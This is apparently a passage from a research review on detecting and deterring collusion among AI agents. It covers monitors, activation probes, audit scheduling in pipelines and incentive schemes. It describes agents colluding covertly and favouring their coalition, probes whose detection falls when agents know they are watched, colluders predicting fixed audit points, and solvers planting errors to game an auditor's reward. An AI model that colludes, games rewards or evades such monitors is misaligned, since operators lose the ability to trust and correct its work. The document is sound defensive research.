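Nakamura and colleagues interpret the results without instructions as mostly hidden collusion, in which agents favour each other but their messages show little sign of it. This interpretation is generous, because only 11 of the 19 models showed a rise, counting even very small ones, and at least 11 would do so about a third of the time if the channel had no effect.

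A paired comparison in the same paper suggests the opposite. Across the 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 points on average, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19. The private channel therefore changed how agents talked but had no reliable effect on what they did.

Individual models may still have colluded in their actions. GPT-4.1-mini had one of the larger advantages, so the researchers retested it on 50 versions of the task, and its advantage rose by 2.18, which was just statistically significant. They call the result exploratory because they picked this model for its high score. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low advantage even when instructed to favour its group.

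The judge's ratings may partly reflect writing style. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rating rose, wrote at length and sounded keen to coordinate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely and its rating didn't change.

Some agents planned to collude but failed to, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi K2 agents were told to favour each other but often chose jobs that didn't help them. Letting them choose before everyone else made little difference, so jobs that would have helped must have been available. Someone who read only their messages would have overestimated the harm.

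Measuring regret requires a known optimum, or at least a record of how the same team performs when it is honest. Measuring coalition advantage also requires a list of suspects, which the researchers had in these experiments. In the contract pool, the orchestrator could use the method to check whether certain workers always end up with the easy batches. The method wouldn't help it check the notice periods, because an orchestrator that knew the right answers could simply compare them with the workers' answers.

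### Reading the messages

A monitor that reads conversations can work without a known optimum. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested such monitors on committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 discussions, some agents had instructions to push covertly for the worse option. Another 1,900 discussions served as honest comparisons, including some in which agents received the same instructions and refused.

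Before the vote, two language-model judges caught only 10% and 25% of the attempts when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. A simple program that counted words and word pairs caught 20%. Both judges were fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small 24B, so a stronger judge might do better.

Collusion was hard to detect largely because the public discussion contained little evidence of it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder openly argued for the group's option before the vote. The paper tries to estimate the most that any reader could detect, using a classifier built from the option each agent supported in each round, which caught 5% of attempts. But the Mistral judge and the word-counting program both did better, so the agents' wording must contain some evidence that their positions don't. The attempts with no public argument were also less dangerous, since they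 made up only 19% of the successful ones.

A stronger model is not necessarily better at judging whether agents are colluding. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every run as collusive, including those of honest groups. In a card game where the colluders' conversation looked ordinary, a Claude Sonnet judge that had seen examples of collusion detected 11 of 20 collusive games.

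Messages can be much more revealing when agents negotiate openly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that a classifier based only on word counts ranked a collusive episode above an honest one 89% of the time on published conversations from the pair experiments described earlier. But when that game was repeated with a Qwen3 model, the agents mentioned the coordination in their verdict explanations or private notes in only two of 229 collusive episodes. A monitor that works on one model may therefore detect almost no collusion by another.

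People also find collusion hard to judge. Three people who rated 36 conversations for Nakamura and colleagues agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had tried to deceive or manipulate others. GPT-5.4's ratings matched the people's about as closely as one person's matched the others', although a moderate difference could go unnoticed in such a small sample.

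Mistaking useful cooperation for collusion can also do harm. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that punishing coordination too readily could make agents so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation.

Monitoring messages requires complete, readable logs. The orchestrator can keep these for channels it runs, but if two workers belong to outside companies, it may have no access to messages they send each other elsewhere.

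### Probing several agents at once

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from agents known to be colluding or honest. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more the agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Aaron Rose, Carissa Cullen and colleagues introduce NARCBench, a set of tests for detecting collusion by combining probe scores from several agents. The basic version has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each scenario, a committee of four agents votes on a choice, once with two colluders and once with none. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of four openly available models, from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

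They compared five ways of combining the four agents' readings. The simplest takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. These invented scores show how the two can differ:

| Committee | Four scores | Highest score | Top pair minus bottom pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.1, 1.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Honest agents discussing a fraud case | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

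Probes can react to honest text about deception, so a discussion of fraud might raise every agent's score. The highest score can't distinguish an honest committee discussing fraud from a colluding one, but the difference between the higher-scoring pair of agents and the lower-scoring pair can. This method assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. If all four did, they might all have similar scores, and the difference would be small.

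Two of the other methods train a second classifier. One uses the average and spread of the scores, and the other uses the activations of all four agents, sorted by score. The fifth method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. No method was best everywhere. Rose and colleagues expected this, because the best test depends on whether collusion makes one agent stand out strongly or several stand out slightly.

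### Familiar and unfamiliar scenarios

The best method for each model reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees from fields absent from the probe's training data, meaning it rated virtually every collusive run above every honest one (guessing gives 0.5). The best methods also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game, without training on card games.

They did worse on six other unfamiliar types of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs. Even the 1% is uncertain, because a detector that raises no false alarms in the 36 honest runs tested could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

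The probes transferred poorly to collusion that the agents hadn't been instructed to carry out. When Rose and colleagues tested them on the pair game, the best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73 and three did no better than guessing. It isn't clear how many of these pairs colluded deliberately and how many made poor judgements.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* offers a likely explanation: the probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. In NARCBench's training data, every colluder had such an instruction and no honest agent did. A probe trained the same way could not distinguish colluders from agents that were given the instruction but refused (AUROC 0.46).

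A new probe, trained with refusers added as honest examples, caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with 1% false alarms. But when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also flagged 59% of the groups that had received the instruction but never acted on it.

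A third probe was trained on activations from agents that had all received the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to collude. It couldn't rely on differences in the prompt, so it better tests whether activations reveal the decision. They do to some extent, but the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, and it was most likely to misclassify agents that were coordinating honestly.

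Detecting an instruction can still be useful when the orchestrator can't see it. A worker might have picked up the instruction from a tampered document, or its owner might have trained it to collude. In an experiment with agents trained to collude, the probe with 86% detection nearly always scored them higher than honest agents, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs.

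Operators therefore need to reset the threshold for each new setting. Even moving between committee votes and code reviews raised the false alarm rate from 1% to between 2.5% and 4%. When agents knew they were being monitored, the detection rate fell from 87% to 71% at the same threshold.

Access to activations is the biggest obstacle in a mixed pool. As Oxford Engineering notes, developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that model's. A company that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only text. If worker 2 runs on the contract company's computers and worker 5 on a supplier's, the orchestrator can probe only worker 2. It would have to rely on the supplier to probe worker 5 and report the result honestly. If the two workers use different models, their activations also can't be compared directly, which rules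 out the method based on similarity.

### How many alarms are right

When collusion is rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is collusive, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of the honest ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 collusive ones and flag 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 1 in 22, would be right. On a test set like NARCBench, where half the runs are collusive, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

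If a fraction b of conversations is collusive, and the detector flags a fraction d of those and a fraction a of honest ones, the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)a).

The next table applies this formula to the detectors from the committee experiment.

| Detector | Attempts caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right if 1 in 1,000 is collusive | Alarms that are right if 1 in 20 is collusive |
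|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 71% |
| Mistral judge | 25% | 1% | 2.4% | 57% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 1% | 4.3% | 70% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 1% | 7.9% | 82% |
| Same probe, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% | 97% |

When collusion is rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more colluders. If the detector in the example caught every collusive conversation, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. If its false alarm rate were instead 0.1% of honest conversations, 49% of its alarms would be correct. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the detector would have to process about 3,000 honest conversations without a false alarm.

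Checking a conversation repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks would flag about 18% of honest conversations. Rose and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, though they haven't tested it. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by how many times likelier the new reading is under collusion than under honest behaviour. It raises an alarm only if the value reaches 100. An honest conversation has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering the alarm, however many rounds it lasts. If every reading were three times likelier under collusion, the alarm would come in the fifth round. The guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents' readings vary, which is difficult when those readings change from one task to another.

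The harm from false alarms also depends on how the orchestrator responds to alarms. If it excluded workers after every alarm, nearly all the workers it removed would be honest. It can instead have a trusted reader reread the flagged contracts, and wait for the result before acting against a worker. In a review with one conversation for each of 1,000 contracts, the detector in the example would raise about 21 alarms, so this rereading would add only about 2% to the work.

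## Choosing where to audit in a pipeline of agents

Rereading a flagged contract is enough when each contract is a separate job. In a pipeline, each agent builds on the previous agent's work, so an early mistake can spread and become harder to recognise. Suppose worker 1 extracts the notice periods, worker 2 calculates the earliest date each supplier could leave, worker 3 writes a summary of the risks, and worker 4 edits it. If worker 1 records 90 days instead of 60, worker 2 gets the wrong date, and the summary may say only that no important supplier can leave before autumn. An auditor who reads that sentence has no number to compare with the contract. The orchestrator therefore has to decide which steps to audit as well as how many.

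### Early and late checks

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested the timing of checks in a four-agent pipeline that wrote financial reports. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output and used a simple program to compare the agents' figures with the correct ones. When the program ran at each of the three handoffs and passed corrections on, 16.2% of the wrong figures survived into the final report. When it ran only at the end, 58.4% survived, compared with 60.7% without any check. The check at the first handoff found 75.4% of the errors, and the two later checks raised the total only to 76.9%.

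This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checks, because the system could not correct a report after the final check. In another of their tests, a similar program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so sending faulty reports back would probably have removed many of them. There is better evidence that errors become harder to detect as they pass through the pipeline. Without the correct figures, GPT-4o found 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

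*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults at different steps of more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later agents often corrected mistakes made in the middle, but no agent came after the last one to correct its mistakes. Steps that combined several inputs were also vulnerable. The number of agents that directly used a step's output made little difference.

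These results are compatible because Singh and Pawar planted all their errors at the start, so they didn't test new mistakes at the end. In the contract pipeline, the orchestrator could check the extracted clauses against the contracts before worker 2 uses the clauses, then check the final summary against the approved figures.

### Placing a limited number of audits

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a method for choosing audit points while the agents work. The system draws a graph of which outputs depend on which others, and gives each output an exposure score:

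exposure = rounds since its author's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

Each output also inherits the exposure of everything it depends on, back to the last audit. The scheduler adds up the exposure of all outputs, chooses the audit that would reduce the sum the most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used its budget.

Suppose all four workers in the contract pipeline were audited in the previous round. Worker 1's output has an exposure of 4, because three later outputs depend on it. Without a new audit, the running totals for the four workers are 4, 7, 9 and 10, which sum to 30. An audit after worker 2 stops workers 3 and 4 from inheriting the first two scores, so the totals become 4, 7, 2 and 3, and the sum falls by 14.

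| Audit after | Exposure of this output | Reduction in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (extracts) | 4 | 12 |
| Worker 2 (calculates) | 3 | 14 |
| Worker 3 (writes) | 2 | 9 |
| Worker 4 (edits) | 1 | 0 |

The scheduler would choose worker 2. If worker 3 had gone five rounds without an audit, its output's exposure would be 10, and auditing it would reduce the sum by 17. The scheduler would then choose worker 3 instead.

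By this formula, auditing the last step has no value because no later step depends on it, although Ro and colleagues found that step to be the most vulnerable. Wang and colleagues add a separate rule that the last round always includes an audit of the agent producing the final result.

The auditor, which is also a language model, reads everything between the previous audit point and the current one. An audit after worker 2 therefore also covers worker 1 if no audit came between them. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, later auditors trust the work up to that point and don't recheck it. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the affected output, discards the work that depends on it, has the agents redo that stretch, and then audits it again. Frequent audits keep these stretches short, so less work is lost.

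### What BRA-Audit achieved, and against whom

The main test used AgentsNet, a set of coordination tasks such as electing a leader or choosing colours so that no two neighbours match. Wang and colleagues compared BRA-Audit with several defences, and two of them, PeerGuard and multi-agent debate, scored slightly higher than BRA-Audit. In PeerGuard, agents inspect each other's work in every round, and in multi-agent debate they discuss their answers repeatedly.

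| Condition | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.816 | 26,700 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.441 | 39,500 |
| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54,500 |
| Attack, PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65,800 |
| Attack, multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76,100 |

BRA-Audit used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate, but about twice as many as the undefended system used when it was not under attack.

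Auditing at all brought most of the benefit, and choosing the audit points well added less. On a set of reasoning problems, the attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 39%. Auditing 40% of the possible points raised it to 82% when Wang and colleagues chose them at random and to 86% when the scheduler chose them. The scheduler had a larger advantage over random selection on an open-ended research task, scoring 0.902 compared with 0.821. On AgentsNet, removing the time since the last audit from the exposure formula lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.758, while removing later outputs lowered it only to 0.793.

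More audits also meant more false alarms. In runs without any attack, auditing 40% of the points led to false alarms in about 5% of the reasoning problems and 6% of the research tasks. Auditing every point raised these rates to 12% and 16%. A false alarm does less harm here than in a defense that excludes suspected agents, because the agents only have to repeat some work.

None of these tests shows how well BRA-Audit works against colluding agents. Wang and colleagues told a fifth of the agents to insert false claims or corrupt intermediate results so that the task would fail. These agents shared a goal, but the paper doesn't describe them communicating or agreeing on a wrong answer. It also uses "malicious" for any agent that produces corrupted information, even by mistake. The other two pipeline studies used planted errors and had no adversary.

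Colluders could cause two problems that independent saboteurs don't. Worker 1 could invent a clause and worker 2 could cite it, so that an auditor reading only their messages would find a consistent record. Once the auditor had approved it, later auditors would treat it as trusted. Colluders who knew the graph and the audit history could also calculate where the next audits would fall, because the scheduler follows a fixed rule. Choosing some audit points at random would make this harder, at a small cost in accuracy. (How often to audit in order to deter cheating belongs with penalties and rewards.)

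Yang and colleagues point out that a defence can only act on what it observes, and that a local observer may miss behaviour that spans several agents or a long record. An audit of one short stretch could therefore miss a scheme whose parts each look harmless.

### Examining the point where agents disagree

When several agents solve the same problem separately, an auditor can concentrate on where their reasoning diverges. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* presents AgentAuditor, a system that does this instead of taking a final vote.

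AgentAuditor splits each agent's explanation into steps and merges steps with similar meanings into a tree. Agents share a branch until their reasoning differs. At each fork, the auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on every branch. It then chooses the best-supported branch, based on whether the facts are right, the logic holds and the answer meets the conditions of the problem. If the auditor's confidence is low, the system keeps several branches and compares them in full at the end.

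Suppose two workers write "the contract has no termination clause" and a third writes "the annex contains a termination clause with 60 days' notice". A vote would accept the first answer. AgentAuditor would compare the evidence for the two claims, and if the auditor could read the annex, it could settle the question by checking one page.

The auditor can see how many agents support each branch, which could bias it towards the majority. To counter this, it was trained on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right.

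In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, AgentAuditor raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points over majority voting in five kinds of multi-agent system. The agents ran on small models, and the gains shrank as the models improved. Agents running Qwen2.5 7B already got 92% to 94% of school mathematics problems right by majority vote, and AgentAuditor improved on that by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

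The overall gain combines cases where AgentAuditor rescued a correct minority with cases where it overturned a correct majority.

| Problems | Correct minorities rescued | Correct majorities overturned |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 65.4% | 2.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 81.8% | 8.3% |

On the competition problems, it therefore improves on voting only if there is at least one correct minority for every ten correct majorities. The paper also compares it with an ordinary language-model judge, but the figures are inconsistent. According to the text, the judge's rescue rate was about 9 points lower on both sets, but in the table its rate on school mathematics is 6.7%, which is 59 points lower.

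AgentAuditor can't correct an error that all the agents share. If every worker overlooks the annex, then whether the tree has one branch or several, each ends in "no such clause", and the auditor can only choose among them. The method's value depends on how often at least one agent is right when the majority is wrong. In the Colombian law study, at least one model was nearly always right, so a perfect auditor could have gained 14 points over the vote. The possible gain would be much smaller with several copies of the same model.

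A simpler option is to keep the vote and audit only close results. In the contract pool with three conditional colluders, votes of three split on 17.5% of contracts, and rereading these would catch 21 of every 22 wrong answers. Rereading the same number of randomly chosen contracts would catch fewer than one in five wrong answers.

Close votes reveal little about mistakes that workers share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) compares checks of close votes with random checks and warns that a wide margin can reflect a single mistake when workers share a faulty source. An orchestrator that checks close votes should therefore also check some unanimous ones.

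### Audit committees drawn at random

All these methods rely on trusted auditors. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be none, and the agents have to audit one another. *SolidWall*, an anonymous manuscript that has not been peer reviewed, proposes that a small committee of agents audit each answer, with members chosen by a shared random draw that no single agent can predict or control. Each agent also has a fixed program, separate from its language model, that releases the answer only if enough committee members approve it.

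Colluders could gain a majority on the committee. Suppose six of 20 agents collude and the committee has five members, three of whom must approve an answer. Of the 15,504 possible committees, 1,820 have exactly three colluders, 210 have four and 6 have five. Colluders therefore have a majority in 2,036, or 13%.

A committee of seven lowers the chance of a colluding majority to 7.8%, and a committee of nine lowers it to 3.8%. Requiring more approvals from a committee of five reduces the risk faster, but it then takes fewer colluders to block a correct answer by withholding approval.

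| Approvals needed from five members | Colluders can approve a wrong answer | Colluders can block a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 87.1% |

The 13% figure also depends on allowing an agent to sit on the committee that audits its own answer. If that isn't allowed, a colluder's answer goes to a committee drawn from the other 19 agents, five of whom collude. With three approvals needed, the chance that colluders capture the committee is 8.4%. Since colluders produce 30% of the answers, about 2.5% of all answers would be wrong and approved, if honest agents never make mistakes.

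The manuscript's experiments provide little evidence about this danger. In the main tests of *SolidWall*, one of eight agents was malicious and an answer needed three approvals from a committee of four, so the malicious agent could not capture a committee. The committees did stop false information from spreading. On one set of questions with the agents arranged in a chain, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 66.3% under attack and recovered to 87.7% with audits.

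The manuscript lists collusion between workers and auditors among its attacks but reports results only for the other attacks. In larger tests with 50 agents, accuracy was 5 to 6 points lower when 30% of the agents were malicious than when none were, but those results don't distinguish errors caused by captured committees from honest auditors' mistakes.

Without an attack, the audits added 35% to the running time, compared with 68% for an earlier system in which agents debated. The audits add less time partly because auditors give a yes or no instead of a new solution. The manuscript argues that the chance of a collective error shrinks rapidly as the committee grows, but this holds only if the auditors make mistakes independently. Five auditors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

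### Auditors that are language models

A language-model auditor often can't tell whether a plausible statement is true unless it can see the source. Singh and Pawar gave five models the first agent's output without the original documents. The models found between 51% and 87% of the planted errors. They were better at spotting wrong percentages, which often looked absurd, than wrong amounts of money, which could be within a company's normal range. A wrong notice period would usually be as plausible as a wrong amount of money.

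Persuasive writing makes the problem worse. In *SolidWall*'s tests, a single auditor easily distinguished crude errors from honest work but rated wrong answers written in an authoritative style as more than 60% likely to be valid.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which agents assess requests and report to a manager. Replacing those agents with more capable ones could make the whole system less secure, largely because the manager treated their confident conclusions as a reason to act. Pairing agents with different levels of expertise in the subject greatly reduced the problem. For the contract review, this suggests giving more weight to the clause an auditor can quote than to its confidence.

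*DeepFact* reports better results for model auditors. Three agents checked claims separately, then each audited another by comparing their verdicts and choosing between them. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited agent's own verdicts, even when the auditor was the weaker of the two. It made little difference which agent audited which, and the paper concludes that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditors' judgement did.

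An auditor can also share a fault with the workers through its tools. For example, if the program that converts scanned contracts to text drops the annexes, the auditor has to check the original scan to notice they are missing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically, without running any language models.

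## Penalties, rewards for reporting, and scoring agents against each other

The orchestrator can deter cheating without catching every case if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Penalties and rewards can therefore make a limited number of audits more effective, if the workers or their owners respond to incentives.

### How many audits deter a cheat

Suppose a worker gains g by cheating on a contract, either because it saves the cost of reading or because a supplier pays it. The orchestrator audits each answer with probability a. If an audit exposes the cheat, the worker forfeits g and also loses L. Compared with honest work, cheating earns on average

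(1 − a)g − aL.

This is zero or less, so that honesty pays at least as well, when

a ≥ g/(g + L).

If L is nine times g, auditing 10% of answers is enough. If L equals g, the orchestrator has to audit half of them.

This condition also covers a worker that plans to cheat only once, which the spot-check limit on the average error rate does not. At an audit rate of 10%, a worker would gain nothing on average from a $5,000 bribe if getting caught meant losing $45,000 in future earnings. If the worker had only $100 in future earnings to lose, the orchestrator would have to audit 98% of answers to deter the same bribe.

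The condition becomes stricter if the worker keeps its gain after an audit, as it might with a bribe paid in advance. Honesty then requires a ≥ g/L, and no audit rate is high enough if L is smaller than g. Weak audits also raise the required rate, which doubles if audits detect only half of the cheats they examine.

Penalizing honest mistakes affects fairness more than deterrence. Suppose an honest worker misreads one contract in ten and loses L whenever an audit finds the mistake. If L is nine times g, the audit rate needed for deterrence rises only from 10% to 11%. But the honest worker loses about a tenth of g per contract on average, so the orchestrator would have to pay it more to keep it in the pool.

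A group runs a greater risk if catching one member exposes the others. Suppose five colluders each cheat on a different contract, and the orchestrator audits each answer with 10% probability. All five escape with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the orchestrator catches the group 41% of the time. If every member then forfeits its gain g and also loses L, the group is deterred when L is at least about 1.4 times g. If L is nine times g, an audit rate of 2.1% is enough.

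These figures depend on evidence that links the colluders, such as an agreement in the message log. Many pairs in the experiments described earlier left no such agreement. The advantage also disappears when all five vote on the same contract, because a single audit can check their shared answer, so the group runs the same 10% risk as a lone cheat.

### When the auditor has incentives too

The deterrence condition assumes that the orchestrator keeps auditing at the chosen rate, but an auditor that earns rewards for catching cheats and bears the cost of each audit may not keep to that rate. Economists call this an inspection game.

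Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply it to a pair of language models, one of which solves problems while the other decides whether to audit the solutions. Suppose the auditor earns 5 points for each cheat it catches and loses 1 point for each audit. If more than 20% of answers are dishonest, the auditor does best to check everything, and the solver no longer gains by cheating. If fewer than 20% are, the auditor does best to stop checking, and the solver can cheat safely. The two sides are in balance, with neither gaining by changing its behaviour, only when 20% of answers are dishonest and the audit rate is g/(g + L).

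| Loss L when caught | Auditor's reward for a catch | Audit rate | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9g | 5 | 10% | 80% |
| 19g | 5 | 5% | 80% |
| 99g | 5 | 1% | 80% |
| 9g | 10 | 10% | 90% |

Raising the penalty therefore doesn't change how often workers answer honestly. At first they cheat less, but the auditor then finds fewer cheats and audits less, until cheating is worth the risk again. To get more honest answers, the orchestrator has to make auditing less burdensome or more rewarding. Punishing the auditor for auditing honest work makes honest answers less common. If it lost 3 extra points for each such audit, only half of the answers would be honest.

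Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents won't necessarily settle at this balance. They proposed changing the rewards during training and tested the idea on programming problems, with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could submit a test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results.

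With this controller, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all attempts and refusals. They stayed at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards and at 62% when only the solver was trained. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with the controller gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one trained on a fixed reward for correct answers. But it solved fewer problems, because it declined to answer much more often. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

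The target that guided the controller is also vulnerable to collusion. It gives 0.5 points when the auditor catches a wrong program but only 0.1 when the solver admits it can't solve the problem. A solver that planted obvious errors for the auditor to find would score better than one that honestly declined.

### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about penalties because its auditor announces audit rates in advance and keeps to them. The paper's examples are claims for benefits and credit, but the numbers also fit a pool of workers that report how difficult each contract was.

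Suppose half of the contracts are routine and half are difficult. The company pays 1 unit for a routine contract and 2 for a difficult one, and it charges 4 units if an audit shows that a worker lied. A worker that calls a routine contract difficult earns 2 − 4a on average, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Lying therefore pays until the audit rate reaches 25%. (This is the deterrence condition again. The lie gains 1, and an exposed liar ends up 3 below an honest worker.)

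Audits below the threshold achieve very little. In the example, honest reports are worth more to the company than false ones, and each audit costs 1 unit. As the audit rate rises from zero to 25%, the company's net benefit per contract rises only from 0 to 0.25. Just above 25%, it jumps to almost 1.9 because every worker reports honestly, and further audits only add to the cost.

If the company doubled the penalty to 8 units, it could halve the audit rate without changing anyone's behaviour. Das and colleagues prove that with a fixed commitment, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the company worse off. The inspection game gives a different result because its auditor stops looking once there is little to find. An orchestrator can avoid that by having an ordinary program select audits at random at a fixed rate, instead of letting a language-model auditor decide when to audit.

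A fixed number of audits can also fail if all the workers lie at once. With 1,000 contracts, honest workers would report 500 as difficult, and slightly more than 125 audits would keep them honest. If every worker called every contract difficult, the same audits would cover only about one claim in eight, and workers would gain by lying. Das and colleagues show that the company needs the capacity for more than 250 audits to rule this out. It will use only about half of that capacity while workers are honest, but it must be able to use the rest when they report suspiciously many difficult contracts.

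### Audits that depend on the answer

In that example, the company audits only reports that call a contract difficult, because nobody gains by calling a difficult contract routine. Concentrating audits on certain answers can backfire if it lets workers avoid audits by giving a false answer that is rarely checked.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied audit penalties with models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. The auditor tests a rating by replacing that part of the input several times and measuring the share of replacements that change the answer. The model loses points based on the squared difference between its rating and that share.

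Even a truthful rating loses some points, because a few tests give only a rough measurement. If a sentence changes the answer half of the time, a truthful rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average with three tests. When the auditor mostly tests the parts that the model rated as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating everything at zero.

Zhang and colleagues calculated what a perfectly self-interested agent would do under different audit rules. When its ratings determined which parts were audited, the agent rated 37% of the influential parts at zero. A bonus for reporting influential parts made it exaggerate the importance of irrelevant ones instead. When the audits ignored the ratings, every report was truthful. Reserving 10% of the audits for parts chosen regardless of the ratings made about 98% of reports truthful.

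Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families nearly always chose the most profitable report when the prompt listed the expected reward for each option. This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the prompt also told them to pick the highest number. They adapted much less when they had to work out the best option from a description of the audit rule, but in repeated games with feedback, they hid more influential parts when audits followed their ratings.

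The same problem arises if the contract company audits only answers that report a termination clause, because a worker can then answer "no such clause" with no risk of an audit. The company therefore has to choose some answers to audit regardless of what the worker said.

A reserve of 10% would probably be too small here, though. With 100 audits for 1,000 contracts, only ten would be chosen without regard to the answer. A false "no such clause" would then be audited about 1% of the time, which deters a worker only if it loses at least 99 times as much when caught as it gains when not. The small reserve worked for Zhang and colleagues because lying only spared their agent a slight loss from measurement errors, whereas a worker that skips a contract saves all the effort of reading it.

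### Giving colluders a reason to report each other

Members of a colluding group already know what an outside audit has to discover. Competition authorities draw on this knowledge through leniency programmes, which offer immunity or a lower fine to companies that confess. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, avoiding a fine of around €1.2 billion. Other members received reductions that depended on how soon and how fully they cooperated. Some authorities also give individual whistleblowers a share of the fines.

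Suppose two workers collude, and each gains $10 if nobody finds out. An audit has a 10% chance of exposing them, in which case each forfeits the gain and pays $50. Staying silent is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4 to each worker. Suppose the orchestrator offers immunity to the first to confess. Two workers who fully trust each other should still stay silent, since confessing earns nothing. But if one thinks there is more than a 14% chance that the other will confess, it should confess too. Adding a reward of more than $4 for the first confession makes confessing the better choice whatever the other worker does, even if the two fully trust each other.

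Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first agent that abandons a collusive pattern and hands over the relevant logs, with smaller benefits for those that follow. A platform could also pay agents for verified reports about others, or run observers whose only task is to look for collusion. Idowu and colleagues also describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing agents, in which the platform guarantees the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. If the guarantee works, prices fall immediately and the platform never has to pay.

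An agent can report only what it recognises as collusion. Idowu and colleagues note that a model may have learned to collude without internally representing the behaviour as collusion, so it would have nothing to report. Agents that remember past interactions may also refuse to deal with an agent that has reported a partner, and that loss could outweigh the benefit of immunity. If the platform pays the rewards itself, agents could collude and then take turns reporting each other to collect them.

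### A test of payments for exposing partners

In the DeepMind case, some agents reported cheating without being paid, but they were mostly reporting others. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether money would turn colluders against their own partners. In its method, which is meant for groups of robots, every agent pays a deposit D when it joins. The first colluder to report its group, with evidence that proves correct, receives the deposits of all the other members.

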